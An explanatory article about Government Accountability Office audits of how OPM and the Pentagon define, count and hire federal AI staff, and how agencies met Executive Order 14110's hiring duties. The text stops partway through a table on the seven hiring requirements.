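# Government Accountability Office reviews of the US federal AI workforce and of hiring under Executive Order 14110

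## What GAO does, and the AI staffing duties it checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examines how federal departments spend money and carry out the law, and publishes its findings. Between December 2023 and September 2024 it issued three reviews that covered the federal employees who build, buy and oversee artificial intelligence. In the first, on civilian agencies, GAO found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring, pay and job classification rules for most of the civil service, had not defined or counted AI jobs as the law required. In the second, also issued in December 2023, it found that the Department of Defense could not identify its AI workers. In the third, it checked 13 requirements from President Biden's executive order on AI, seven of them about hiring, and rated all 13 complete.

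GAO found failure in December and full compliance the following September. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how GAO tests an agency and how differently Congress and two presidents worded the duties it was testing.

### How an audit runs

Government Executive (2025) reported that 95 percent of GAO's work starts in Congress, half as mandates (studies ordered in legislation) and half as requests from committee leaders, with more than 600 new ones arriving each year. GAO (2025) says it treats requests from a committee's chair and its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, equally. Congress picks the subject but, according to GAO, has no say over the method or the findings.

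The head of GAO, the Comptroller General, can also open a review without a request. Both civilian AI reviews, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), began that way.

These were performance audits, which check whether an agency is doing what it is supposed to do. GAO says the team first spends about three months designing a method. It later sends the audited agencies a draft for comment. The 2024 review covered 13 of the more than 100 requirements in Biden's order. GAO chose those that were due within 150 days (by the end of March 2024), affected AI management and talent across the government, and had a clear deliverable. Agencies supplied documents such as memoranda, draft guidance and presidential fact sheets. Auditors compared each document with the wording of the requirement and interviewed officials. GAO sent the draft to five offices and agencies;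 two returned technical comments and three had no comments. The review ran from January to September 2024.

GAO used three ratings:

- **Fully implemented:** the agency's evidence satisfied the whole requirement.
- **Partially implemented:** the evidence satisfied some of it.
- **Not implemented:** the agency gave no evidence that satisfied any of it.

The scale compares evidence with the wording of each duty, so a rating can be only as strict as that wording. Biden's order told OPM to "consider" authorising excepted service appointments, which let agencies hire outside the normal competitive process. Proof that OPM considered the idea is enough for the top rating, even if nobody was hired as a result. The preference for clear deliverables has a similar effect, since it favours duties that an agency can prove it met with a document.

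When GAO finds a gap, it makes a recommendation, asks the agency whether it agrees, and tracks progress, sometimes for years. It cannot compel the agency to act. GAO's *Human Capital*, a July 2014 review of how the government classifies jobs, recommended that OPM track and prioritise updates to its job standards. OPM rejected this, saying it already did so, but gave GAO no documents to show it. It accepted a different recommendation, to look at ways of modernising the whole system. In March 2024, almost ten years later, OPM told GAO that it was preparing to do this and planned to update several fields of work, including AI.

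GAO also depends on agencies to hand over their records, and some have recently failed to do so. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published that September, reports that auditors could not determine what access teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's efficiency initiative, had to computer systems at six agencies. Four of the agencies gave partial information and two did not respond. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two of the six challenged GAO's authority to investigate. In one of these challenges, the general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration denied that GAO could audit at a ranking member's request, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026). GAO replied that the law gives it a right to the information regardless.

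That objection could not have applied to the two civilian AI reviews, because no ranking member requested them, but it could well obstruct a follow-up. According to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*, GAO's general counsel has told staff that some agencies now refuse requests for this reason, and that GAO has been unable to get some kinds of records it used to receive without trouble.

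GAO still plans to assess how the government uses and oversees AI. This is a goal in its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, which also calls for GAO to hire its own AI and data specialists faster, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). Meanwhile, GAO's IT unit has lost many of its staff.

### Why a job category matters

Several of the duties GAO checked concern an "occupational series", a numbered category of federal jobs such as series 2210 for IT specialists. The General Schedule, the main classification system for white-collar civil servants, had 420 occupations in 23 families when GAO reviewed it in 2014. Congress set its 15 grades in law. OPM publishes a standard for each occupation that describes the typical duties, tasks and experience.

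An agency can count its IT specialists by pulling the records of everyone in occupational series 2210. It can't count its AI staff this way if they have no series of their own and no label within another one. A machine-learning engineer may be in 2210 with people who run the help desk, while a colleague who does nearly the same work is classified as a statistician or a computer scientist. The personnel records would all be accurate, but nobody could use them to work out how many AI specialists the government has.

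Agencies use the same categories when they hire. A manager must place a job in a series before advertising it, and the series affects what applicants must show. OPM also grants special hiring permissions for particular occupations. One of these is direct hire authority, which lets an agency hire qualified applicants without the usual competitive rating and ranking. OPM granted this authority for AI work in specific occupations after Biden's order, as HSToday's *OPM releases hiring authorities for advancing government use of AI* reported. An AI job placed in the wrong series may not qualify for this faster process.

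OPM has been slow to change the categories. GAO found that between 2003 and 2014 OPM issued 14 new standards and revised almost 20 percent of the existing ones, while 124 occupations had gone without any published review or update since 1990. A new series would not guarantee an accurate count, because agencies decide which series each job belongs in, and in 2014 OPM officials told GAO that they had not reviewed any agency's classification programme since the 1980s. The share of white-collar staff in alternative personnel systems, many of which use fewer and broader job groups, also grew from 6 percent in 1988 to 21 percent in 2013. The shift was strongest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where most AI staff probably work.

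### December 2020: an order and a law

The duties came in two batches, almost three years apart. The first batch is in two documents from the last weeks of President Trump's first term, and the text of both appears in Title 40 of the U.S. Code (*Public Buildings, Property, and Works*).

On 3 December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government. Section 7 gave OPM two tasks about rotational programmes, which place employees in another office or agency for a limited period. OPM had 45 days, until 17 January 2021, to draw up an inventory of these programmes and work out how they could bring more AI expertise into agencies. It then had 180 days from creating the inventory to issue a report recommending how best to use the programmes. If OPM created the inventory on the last permitted day, the report was due by 16 July 2021. Read literally, the order set no deadline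 for the report if OPM never created the inventory.

The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020. Its section 105 gave OPM 18 months to do four things:

1. identify the key skills and competencies that AI positions need;
2. establish an occupational series for jobs whose primary duties relate to AI, or update an existing series to include them;
3. estimate, "to the extent appropriate", how many federal employees hold AI-related positions, agency by agency;
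4. use that estimate to forecast how many such employees each agency will need in two years and in five.

The deadline, eighteen months from enactment, was 27 June 2022. Nextgov's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) gave it as July 2022, which is slightly late. OPM also had to send two congressional committees a plan and timetable for the work within 120 days of enactment, by 26 April 2021.

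Each of the four tasks depends on the one before, so an early delay holds up the rest. It is hard to place AI jobs in a series before deciding which skills make a job an AI job, and hard to count the people in those jobs before they are defined. The text explicitly requires the last task, the forecast, to use the headcount.

Congress also gave OPM some discretion over the headcount, the only task the Act qualifies with the words "to the extent appropriate." The Act does not explain who judges what is appropriate or how. In an OPM memo to agencies, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, Hinton later listed the headcount among OPM's obligations without that qualification. The memo also described the first task as issuing regulations on skills, though the Act asks OPM only to identify them.

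An earlier version of the bill called for forecasts over three and ten years, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 116-225*. The shorter horizons in the final Act are probably easier to get right, but section 105 requires OPM to do the exercise only once, and even a perfect headcount in June 2022 would soon have been out of date. By contrast, section 104 requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management instructions to agencies, to update its AI guidance every two years for a decade.

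### October 2023: the talent surge

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 10.2, "Increasing AI Talent in Government", launched what the administration called an AI talent surge, a drive to recruit AI specialists and the technical staff who support them. The work fell partly on OPM and partly on schemes that already placed technologists in agencies, such as the US Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows. GAO later checked seven of the section's requirements:

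| Duty | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Identify priority areas for AI talent, the types of talent to recruit first, and faster hiring routes | Office of Science and Technology Policy and OMB | December 2023 |
| Convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | December 2023 |
| Develop and carry out plans for rapid recruitment | OPM, US Digital Service, US Digital Corps, Presidential Innovation Fellows | December 2023 |
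| Assess whether agencies need looser rules on hiring and working arrangements | OPM | December 2023 |
| Consider authorising excepted service appointments | OPM | December 2023 |
| Coordinate a pooled hiring action, in which agencies recruit jointly | OPM | January 2024 |
| Issue guidance on pay flexibilities | OPM | By end of March 2024 |

These deadlines were far tighter than the 18 months the AI in Government Act gave OPM for its four tasks. Government Executive (2023) noted that the recruitment schemes had 45 days to produce their plans, which meant a deadline of 14 December 2023. The tasks were also much lighter. Most required a meeting, a review, a plan or a piece of guidance, which a determined office can complete in two or three months. None of the seven required finding out how many AI staff the government has, needs or has hired.

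Section 10.2 did contain one duty closer to that question. The task force had to track the growth of AI capacity in the federal government and, according to Government Executive, report on it to the president within 180 days. That deadline, 27 April 2024, fell about a month after the cut-off GAO chose for its review.

### Which duties outlast a president

An executive order rests on the president's authority alone, so a later president can revoke it, while a law binds every administration until Congress changes it or it expires. An order can stay in force under a new president if it isn't revoked. Executive Order 13960 remained in effect when Biden replaced Trump, and GAO was still testing agencies against it in December 2023. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, which ended the hiring duties in section 10.2.

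OPM's four tasks under the AI in Government Act are more durable because section 105, which sets them out, has no expiry clause in the U.S. Code. By contrast, section 103, which created an AI Center of Excellence to help agencies adopt the technology, expired in December 2025, five years after enactment. Missing a deadline does not cancel OPM's tasks either, so it still owes Congress any unfinished work.

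## December 2023: the personnel office had not defined or counted AI jobs

GAO began its review of civilian agencies in April 2022, two months before OPM's deadline under the AI in Government Act, and published it on 12 December 2023. By then, almost a year and a half after the deadline, OPM had shown auditors that it had finished only one of the Act's four tasks, which was to list the skills that AI jobs need.

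GAO covered 23 major civilian agencies and left out the Department of Defense, whose AI work it had recently audited. It reviewed 18 requirements from the Act, two executive orders and an OMB memorandum, and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Most of the recommendations were not about staffing. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information about theirs. OPM was responsible for the staffing failures, while the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme had met its requirement by opening an AI track in March 2020, nine months before the order that called for one.

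### OPM's four requirements

GAO grouped OPM's duties into four requirements and rated them as they stood in September 2023.

GAO rated the requirement to send Congress a plan as implemented, although OPM sent its plan and timetable in December 2021, more than seven months late. The plan had six phases, with work running into fiscal year 2023, which began three months after the Act's deadline, so OPM was telling Congress half a year before the deadline that it expected to miss it.

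GAO treated the Act's four tasks (the skills list, the job series, the headcount and the forecast) as a single requirement, which it rated partially implemented. OPM had completed the skills list in July 2023 with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Hinton, the list contained 43 general competencies and 14 technical ones. OPM had not created or updated a job series, and GAO found no headcount or forecast. The rating would have been the same if OPM had finished three of the tasks instead of one.

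OPM had not produced the inventory of rotation programmes that Executive Order 13960 required by January 2021. OPM officials told GAO that they would first write guidance on identifying AI work and decide which skills it required, and would then ask agencies what programmes they had. They gave no completion date. An agency can list its rotation programmes without knowing which of its jobs count as AI work, so OPM probably delayed the easiest part of the task for no good reason.

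**A report on using those programmes: not implemented.** OPM could not write this until the inventory existed.

### The harm GAO expected

Agencies rely on OPM to tell them which positions are AI positions and what those positions require. GAO warned that until OPM finished this work, agencies would probably struggle to do it themselves. It said this could lead to duplicated effort, wasted money and inconsistent ways of judging how much AI expertise an agency has or needs.

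This was a prediction, and GAO did not estimate the waste or name any agency that had hired badly for lack of a job series. The best support for it was OPM's statement to GAO that agencies had not yet firmly decided which of their occupations involve AI work. If so, two agencies with similar staff could easily have reported very different numbers of AI workers.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, made a related criticism in February 2024. He told Nextgov that OPM had done well since Biden's order, but that the "puzzling delays" in carrying out the Act reflected deeper problems in federal hiring. Without a forecast and a job series, he said, the talent surge could become a "talent blip". His argument is that an agency can hire quickly without a forecast, but cannot tell whether it has hired enough people or the right ones.

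### OPM's defence

OPM gave auditors two explanations for the lack of an AI job series. Its officials said that AI work spans so many occupations that neither one AI series nor several would suit agencies' needs. They also said that competing legislative priorities had delayed the decision on whether to create or update a series until the summer of 2023. The first explanation implies that OPM had already decided against a series, which is hard to reconcile with a delayed decision. The two may describe different stages of the same process, because OPM finished its study of AI occupations only in July 2023.

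In its formal reply, written on 29 November 2023, OPM raised only the objection on the merits. It said in the letter, which GAO printed as an appendix, that its study had confirmed that people do AI work in many occupational series. OPM would therefore issue a guide to help agencies identify AI work, classify the positions and judge applicants.

OPM also said it had already completed the headcount and the forecast. On 20 June 2023 it had written to the 24 agencies required by law to have a chief human capital officer, asking how many employees in each occupational series were doing AI work on 1 June. Twenty-three replied, reporting AI work in 84 occupations. OPM used the replies to estimate how many employees agencies would need for AI work in fiscal years 2025 and 2028.

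The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said it had produced its estimates from the information it had. It called a forecast "extremely premature" and expected the numbers to "dramatically change" as agencies got better at recognising AI work.

Parts of this defence are persuasive. The finding of 84 occupations is good evidence that no single series could cover everyone who works on AI. An AI specialist at a health agency may need training in statistics or medicine as much as in software, and a separate AI series could make it harder for job requirements to reflect that. Guidance is also easier to change than job standards, which OPM is slow to revise. A series written in 2022 might have stayed in force long after the technology had changed.

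But the Act also allowed OPM to update an existing series, as OPM acknowledged in its letter. OPM explained why it would not create AI series, but not why it could not revise an existing standard, such as the one for IT specialists, to show where AI jobs belong.

The figure of 84 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because OPM had asked agencies about employees performing AI work, while the Act called for a series covering positions whose *primary duties* relate to AI. An economist who occasionally builds a forecasting model could count as performing AI work. People whose main job is AI may be concentrated in far fewer occupations, but OPM's letter gives no breakdown that would show whether they are.

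The objection to a series also does not excuse the delay in counting. Congress made the headcount and the forecast separate tasks, and OPM showed that it could produce both without a series by asking agencies. However, it lacked a shared definition. OPM sent out its questions 16 days before it published the AI skills list and ten months before it published criteria for identifying an AI position, so agencies had to decide for themselves whom to include.

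The count had other gaps. One of the 24 agencies did not reply, and OPM did not survey smaller agencies, though the Act calls for an estimate for each agency. The Act's phrase "to the extent appropriate" might permit this. OPM's letter gives no total for any agency or for the government as a whole.

GAO noted in the final report that OPM had supplied no documents to show that the headcount and forecast existed, and it kept its recommendation unchanged. The two agencies also gave different accounts of the timing. GAO reported that OPM planned to start the headcount after its occupational study and to survey agencies about rotation programmes after that, but OPM wrote in its letter that the June 2023 survey had already covered both. GAO did not explain the discrepancy. It may have conducted its interviews before the survey, or the officials it spoke to may not have known about the survey.

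### The guidance OPM issued instead

OPM published its classification guidance on 29 April 2024. In the covering memo, Hinton stated that it met the requirements of the Act. The guidance lets agencies add "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in brackets to the titles of jobs in other occupations, rather than creating a new occupational series. A statistician who works mainly on AI can therefore stay in the statistics series and have an AI label in their job title.

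To decide whether a position involves AI work, an agency applies four tests:

1. the work fits OPM's definition of AI work, which centres on designing and developing systems that use techniques such as machine learning;
2. the employee does it regularly and continuously;
3. it takes up at least 25 percent of the employee's time;
4. the agency would have to require advanced AI knowledge and skills when hiring for the job.

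This is much more precise than anything agencies had when they answered the June 2023 survey. It also partly solves the counting problem, because personnel staff can search for a label in a job title.

However, a job can pass the third test with 25 percent AI work, while the memo reserves the "AI" title for people who do AI work most of the time. An employee who spends a third of the week building AI systems could therefore hold an AI position without "AI" in the job title. A search by title would miss such employees, although it might come closer to the Act's category of jobs whose primary duties relate to AI.

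OPM invited comments until 29 May 2024 and allowed agencies to use the guidance in the meantime. Agencies normally have a year to apply new classification policy. Hinton repeated that OPM had completed the headcount and the forecast, and added that it had handled them separately from the guidance. The memo contains no figures, and OPM appears never to have published any.

In February 2024, OPM began surveying people who do AI work to check whether it had chosen the right competencies for its skills list, Nextgov reported. That spring it issued the result as a competency model, which agencies can use to write job advertisements and assess applicants. After surveying employees and supervisors in the civil engineering series, it produced another model for civil engineers who use AI. So OPM can fit AI skills to an existing occupation, although a competency model does not change the occupation's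 official standard.

OPM did announce one large change to an existing series, IT management (number 2210). MeriTalk reported in 2024 that OPM would move hiring for the series to a fully skills-based approach by summer 2025. This is probably the most obvious series to update for AI, but the change concerned how agencies choose among applicants. The announcement did not add AI jobs to the series or distinguish them from other jobs in it.

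### What became of the recommendations

GAO made four recommendations to OPM. GAO's recommendation page still listed two as open in April 2026, though the latest notes on all four date from mid-2024.

| Recommendation | OPM's reply, November 2023 | GAO's latest assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Create or update a job series; produce the headcount and forecast | Partly agreed | Open. Headcount and forecast done, series not (May 2024) |
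| 5. List rotation programmes and work out how they could spread AI expertise | Agreed | Closed as implemented (July 2024) |
| 6. Report on how best to use those programmes | Agreed | Closed as implemented (July 2024) |
| 7. Bring OPM's own AI systems into line with Executive Order 13960, or retire them | Agreed | Open. No update from OPM (July 2024) |

In February 2024 OPM published a memo containing both the inventory of rotation programmes and advice on expanding them. GAO accepted the memo that July and closed recommendations 5 and 6. The inventory was three years late. It may also have been short, since OPM had said in its November letter that agencies reported only a limited number of programmes. The closures are not evidence that any AI specialist changed office as a result.

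GAO accepted by May 2024 that OPM had produced the headcount and forecast under recommendation 4. It did not say what evidence had changed its mind, and its note contains no numbers. GAO confirmed only that the estimates exist, and OPM was the first to doubt their accuracy.

The job series is still in dispute. OPM's *Appendix*, a status report on GAO recommendations that accompanies its budget request, lists recommendation 4 among those for which OPM has completed corrective action and is reporting this to GAO. It mentions events of December 2025, so it is much more recent than GAO's note. OPM does not say what the action was, but it is most likely relying on the April 2024 guidance, which it has always presented as its way of meeting the Act.

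GAO could reasonably decide either way. The guidance did not change the standards for existing series, so on a plain reading of the Act it is not an update. But in the same review, GAO has already closed a recommendation that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI policy, because Biden's executive order listed OMB's planned actions and deadlines. GAO might likewise accept a bracketed job title that works across many series as an adequate equivalent. GAO did not mention the guidance in its May 2024 note, when the guidance was only weeks old, so it is unclear whether GAO had considered it.

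Recommendation 7 concerns OPM's own use of AI. OPM had reported three uses to OMB, and one of its systems suggests vacancies to people searching the government's jobs website. OPM agreed in November 2023 to review its systems, but had not sent GAO an update by July 2024. OPM's status report omits Recommendation 7 without explanation, although by law it should include every GAO recommendation open for more than a year.

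### OPM's wider record

OPM is generally slow to act on GAO's recommendations. The head of GAO wrote in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter to OPM's acting director, that agencies across the government had carried out 75 percent of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, compared with about 33 percent for OPM. OPM had 78 open recommendations in April 2024.

GAO marked 16 of these as priorities, including the 2014 recommendation to modernise the whole classification system but not the one on the AI job series. By August 2025 OPM had carried out three of the 16 and GAO had added another, leaving 14, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). OPM still describes its work on the classification system as in progress, more than eleven years after GAO asked for it.

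OPM may now find it harder to repeat the headcount. OPM says in its status report that staff cuts in 2025 affected the unit that manages its workforce data, and that it has had to rethink its timetable for publishing government payroll data. It does not connect the cuts with AI staffing, but any new count of AI workers from personnel records would depend on similar data.

GAO reported that by July 2025, agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations it made in December 2023. OPM had implemented two, and OMB and the Department of Transportation had implemented one each. Sixteen of the 19 agencies had not implemented any.

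GAO published that figure in September 2025, in a review that listed 94 AI requirements then in force across the government. The list includes 15 duties for OMB and 51 for agencies in general. It omits OPM's tasks under the AI in Government Act because GAO included only requirements with continuing or future deliverables, and OPM's were one-time tasks. Anyone using the list to find unfinished work would therefore miss the job series.

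One duty on the list concerns the size of the AI workforce. A 2022 law on semiconductors and research requires the National Science Foundation to work with OPM to report to Congress at least every three years on a scholarship scheme for students who go on to government AI jobs. The report must include "any recent statistics" on the size and make-up of the federal AI workforce, but that wording does not require either agency to collect new figures.

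## December 2023: the Pentagon could not identify its AI workforce

On 14 December 2023, two days after its civilian review, GAO reported that the Department of Defense (DoD) could not fully identify its AI workers or the jobs that needed AI skills. The House Armed Services Committee had asked for the review in its report on the fiscal 2022 defence bill. DoD had designed the labels it needed to count these workers, but had not entered them in its personnel records, assigned anyone to do so, or set a deadline.

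GAO judged the Pentagon against its own commitments, mainly a standing instruction on how to assess civilian staff and forecast needs, and a 2018 strategy that made building an AI workforce a priority. OPM had missed a legal deadline, but GAO did not accuse the Pentagon of doing so. It gathered evidence from the five military services and six research and intelligence organisations. GAO picked the six partly because they had a good reputation for using AI, so the rest of the department was probably no better organised.

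### From a definition to a headcount

The Pentagon defines a workforce by describing it precisely enough to decide who belongs to it. It then identifies the members by entering codes in its personnel data systems. For civilians, the code is usually OPM's occupational series, while each military service has its own codes for uniformed personnel. An OPM series for AI work would therefore have identified only civilians.

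The Pentagon can get round this with "work roles", sets of tasks that need particular skills. The same role code can go on a civilian's record and an officer's, whatever their occupations. The department had already used work roles to help define its cyber workforce, which AFCEA, a military communications association, puts at roughly 175,000 people. In September 2022 it added five AI roles to the same framework:

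- **AI/machine learning specialist (code 623):** designs, builds and modifies AI tools.
- **AI test and evaluation specialist (672):** checks that AI systems are reliable and secure.
- **AI risk and ethics specialist (733):** assesses technical and social risks and teaches developers about them.
- **AI adoption specialist (753):** helps people use AI tools.
- **AI innovation leader (902):** sets an organisation's AI plans and policy.

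The roles are described in detail, and the first alone has 21 tasks and 50 statements of required knowledge, skills and abilities. The set is broader than the definition OPM adopted in 2024, which centres on designing and developing AI systems. An adoption specialist might not meet that definition, so a Pentagon headcount based on these roles may not be comparable with a civilian one.

Writing the roles was the part the Pentagon had finished. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its AI policy, told GAO that five more steps remained:

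| Remaining step | Offices that might do it | Expected date, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the five role codes in personnel data systems | CDAO, the under secretary for personnel, the services and other organisations | None |
| Decide which tasks and skills in each role are essential | CDAO, chief information officer | None |
| Give CDAO a vote on the board that approves work roles | CDAO, chief information officer | None |
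| Update the directive and manual on the cyber workforce | CDAO, chief information officer | January 2025 |
| Set the education, training and other qualifications for each role | CDAO, chief information officer, the services and other organisations | None |

The offices in the middle column were only candidates for the work. CDAO had briefed them in 2022 and early 2023 on what they might have to do but had not assigned them the work, although GAO found that CDAO had the authority to do so. Pentagon documents stated that the data systems could already accept the codes, so technology was not preventing the coding either.

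CDAO officials said they did not want to finish defining the workforce until OPM had completed its own work on AI jobs. Waiting made sense for the final definition, which the Pentagon might otherwise have had to change, but not for other steps, such as giving CDAO a vote on a board. GAO argued that the Pentagon could start at once because OPM would finish long before the Pentagon did. OPM's guidance came out in April 2024, about seven months later than OPM had told GAO to expect but still nine months before the only date the Pentagon had set.

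### What the Pentagon could not answer

Until it finished these steps, GAO said, the Pentagon could not answer several basic questions:

- Who is in the AI workforce, and who should be?
- Which positions need people with AI skills?
- What is the current state of the workforce?
- What will the department need in future?

GovCIO Media's *DOD Shifts Cyber Workforce Strategy to Prioritize Skills Over Pedigree* explains that the Pentagon codes both positions and individuals, then compares the two to find gaps. The position codes show demand and the personal codes show supply. If a command had 40 posts coded for machine learning specialists and 25 qualified people, it would be 15 short. Planners could then estimate the shortage in five years' time by allowing for retirements and new projects, but without the codes they have no reliable starting figure.

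Some evidence suggests that the missing definition was already delaying planning. In 2021 CDAO's predecessor, the Joint AI Center, interviewed staff from 16 Pentagon organisations, and 11 cited the lack of a definition as a reason they had not begun an AI workforce strategy. This is stronger evidence than GAO offered in its civilian review, where it only predicted harm. However, organisations that had neglected their planning might also have used the missing definition as an excuse.

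The Joint AI Center also surveyed civilians who described themselves as doing AI work. Of the 93 who replied, just over a quarter were operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve decisions. Others were computer scientists, IT specialists and meteorologists. The sample was too small and self-selected to estimate the workforce's size, but it shows that a search of computing jobs alone would miss many AI workers.

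Some organisations had found partial solutions. Managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could search personnel records for AI-related skills. The Army Research Laboratory tracked three areas of competence that covered most of its AI staff, and the Air Force had six markers for AI experience or training, but only for enlisted personnel. These methods may work well locally, but the Pentagon could not add up the results because each organisation counted something different.

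### Recruiting without a count

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was recruiting AI staff through the many methods available to it. Several organisations used direct hire authority to recruit civilians and special pay authorities to offer higher salaries. Army Futures Command used direct commissioning, which lets a service appoint people with suitable training or experience as officers straight away, at ranks as high as colonel (captain in the Navy).

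Other tools targeted students and recent graduates. The Air Force repaid up to $30,000 of student loans in return for three years of service. The Pentagon's SMART scholarships paid full tuition and a stipend, and students owed a year of civilian service for each year of funding. The Army Research Laboratory recruited through regional sites in five states, and some laboratories offered telework.

GAO described these tools but did not assess how well they worked. The Pentagon would probably have struggled to assess them, because it had no consistent way to distinguish AI recruits from other recruits.

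The Pentagon's Human Capital Operating Plan is supposed to explain how the department will find the staff to meet the goals in its strategic plan. One of those goals was to adopt AI faster, and the department's annual performance plan named a lack of AI expertise and literacy as a major obstacle. The human capital plan mentioned neither the goal nor the obstacle.

The plans also used different terms. The strategic and performance plans called for yearly workforce assessments covering "critical technology areas", which include AI, quantum science and biotechnology. The human capital plan called for an inventory of skills gaps and referred to the "innovation workforce" and "digital talent". A biotechnologist works in a critical technology area but may not count as digital talent, so an inventory of digital talent could not replace an assessment of the workforce in critical technology areas.

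A Pentagon personnel official told GAO that the plans were aligned. GAO disagreed and warned that the military services could copy the inconsistent terms into their own plans. The inconsistent terms were a smaller problem than the missing codes, because the Pentagon could fix the wording and still be unable to identify its AI workers.

### The Pentagon's objections

GAO made three recommendations:

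1. CDAO should assign responsibility for the remaining steps to define and identify the AI workforce.
2. CDAO should set a timeline for those steps.
3. The under secretary for personnel should bring the human capital plan into line with the strategic and performance plans and use consistent AI terms.

The Pentagon partly agreed with all three recommendations. In its written reply to the first two, it accused GAO of "a conflation of workforce definition and identification processes" for work roles and occupational series, and said GAO had put the steps in the wrong order.

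GAO rejected the charge of confusion. It said its analysis was based on OPM's and the Pentagon's own guidance, and that the Pentagon had never explained what the confusion was. However, it removed the draft's examples of remaining steps from both recommendations. These were coding the work roles, developing an AI competency model and deciding the scope of the workforce.

The Pentagon's suggested rewording suggests that it objected to GAO's draft putting coding first. It wanted to publish guidance and set qualifications before asking its organisations to code anything. The competency model may explain the other complaint, because the Pentagon was then working on one for data science, an occupational series. CDAO had also planned a model for AI, but told GAO in November 2023 that it had dropped the idea.

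The Pentagon was probably right about the examples. This did not weaken GAO's main finding, because the Pentagon still listed unfinished steps and asked for a timeline in its own rewording. GAO removed the examples, which gave the department more freedom to choose its approach but made it harder to tell when the work is complete.

The Pentagon also asked GAO to mention coordination with the under secretary for personnel in the first two recommendations, and engaging stakeholders in the third. GAO refused both changes, saying the offices involved could already do these things.

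### What the Pentagon promised, and what it has done

In August 2024 the Pentagon sent GAO a plan for carrying out the recommendations. As of September 2025, GAO had received nothing further and still listed all three as open.

The Pentagon now fully agreed with the first recommendation. It promised to update its guidance and establish digital and AI officers across the department to help identify the workforce, all by the end of March 2027. On the second recommendation, it said CDAO and its partners would code the AI work roles by September 2026, but that it needed more money to carry out the recommendation fully. The Pentagon had told GAO that guidance should come before coding, yet it planned to finish the coding six months before the guidance.

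GAO rated only the third recommendation as partially addressed. The new human capital plan included pilot programs for recruiting AI staff, with measures such as how long hiring took. But it still used both "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", even though a September 2023 Pentagon memo had called for common terms.

The Pentagon probably missed its September 2026 deadline for coding, although the evidence is indirect. In a review of the Pentagon's responsible use of AI published on 14 October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that these included the workforce recommendations, which GAO said were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon could have finished the coding after May, but GAO would have had less reason to involve Congress if it had seen the work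 nearing completion.

Other steps were also running late. The Pentagon had expected to update its cyber workforce directive by January 2025, but DoD's *An Introduction to the DCWF* (2025), training material from December 2025, still cites the October 2020 version. In March 2025, DoD said that the qualification options for data and AI roles needed further checks before it could publish them. In August 2025, DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025) announced a collection of qualification data on cybersecurity, IT and supporting staff but did not mention AI roles.

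DoD (2025) published a new version of its guidance on coding work roles in December 2025. CDAO's undated web page *DoW Digital Workforce* lists this coding among the office's priorities. The page uses the name Department of War, which the Trump administration introduced in September 2025, so the coding was probably still unfinished after that date.

CDAO may also have less influence than it did when GAO made its recommendations. It reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, which could make it harder for CDAO to assign work to other parts of the department. It is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO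 could report those seven vacancies because it had a list of authorised posts, but the Pentagon has no such list of AI posts across the department.

The missing codes matter more now because the workforce has changed. Defense One (2026) reported that about 110,000 civilians, or 14 percent, left the Pentagon within a year of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth taking office, while it hired about 30,000. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the department launched "War Force" in June 2026 to recruit young technologists for two years. Without a reliable count from before the cuts, the Pentagon cannot tell how many AI specialists it lost or whether the new recruits will be enough to replace them.

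## September 2024: all 13 audited requirements of the order rated complete

On 9 September 2024 GAO reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it tested in President Biden's AI order. Seven concerned hiring, and agencies seem to have met those on time. But none of them required an agency to hire anyone, and GAO did not check how many people joined. The Biden administration later said that more than 250 had. According to former officials, most of them had left by the spring of 2025.

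### The duties GAO left out

GAO tested 13 requirements, all due by the end of March 2024, out of the more than 100 it counted in the order. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150. On either count, GAO tested roughly a tenth of the requirements.

The March cut-off excluded at least three hiring duties in section 10.2:

- the AI and Technology Talent Task Force's progress report to the president, due on 27 April 2024;
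- OPM's guidance on skills-based hiring for AI jobs, which means choosing applicants for what they can do rather than for their degrees;
- a government-wide working group on recruiting technology staff.

Agencies appear to have carried out all three. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force submitted its report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a day early. MeriTalk reported the release of the skills guidance, and OPM (2024) listed the working group among its achievements. GAO's cut-off therefore did not leave out an obvious failure. An appendix to GAO's report includes the order's instruction to track AI hiring, but the evidence GAO cited for the task force's top rating was that the group had met.

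### How agencies met the seven hiring requirements

| Requirement | Due | Evidence GAO accepted | Date of action |
|---|---|---|---|
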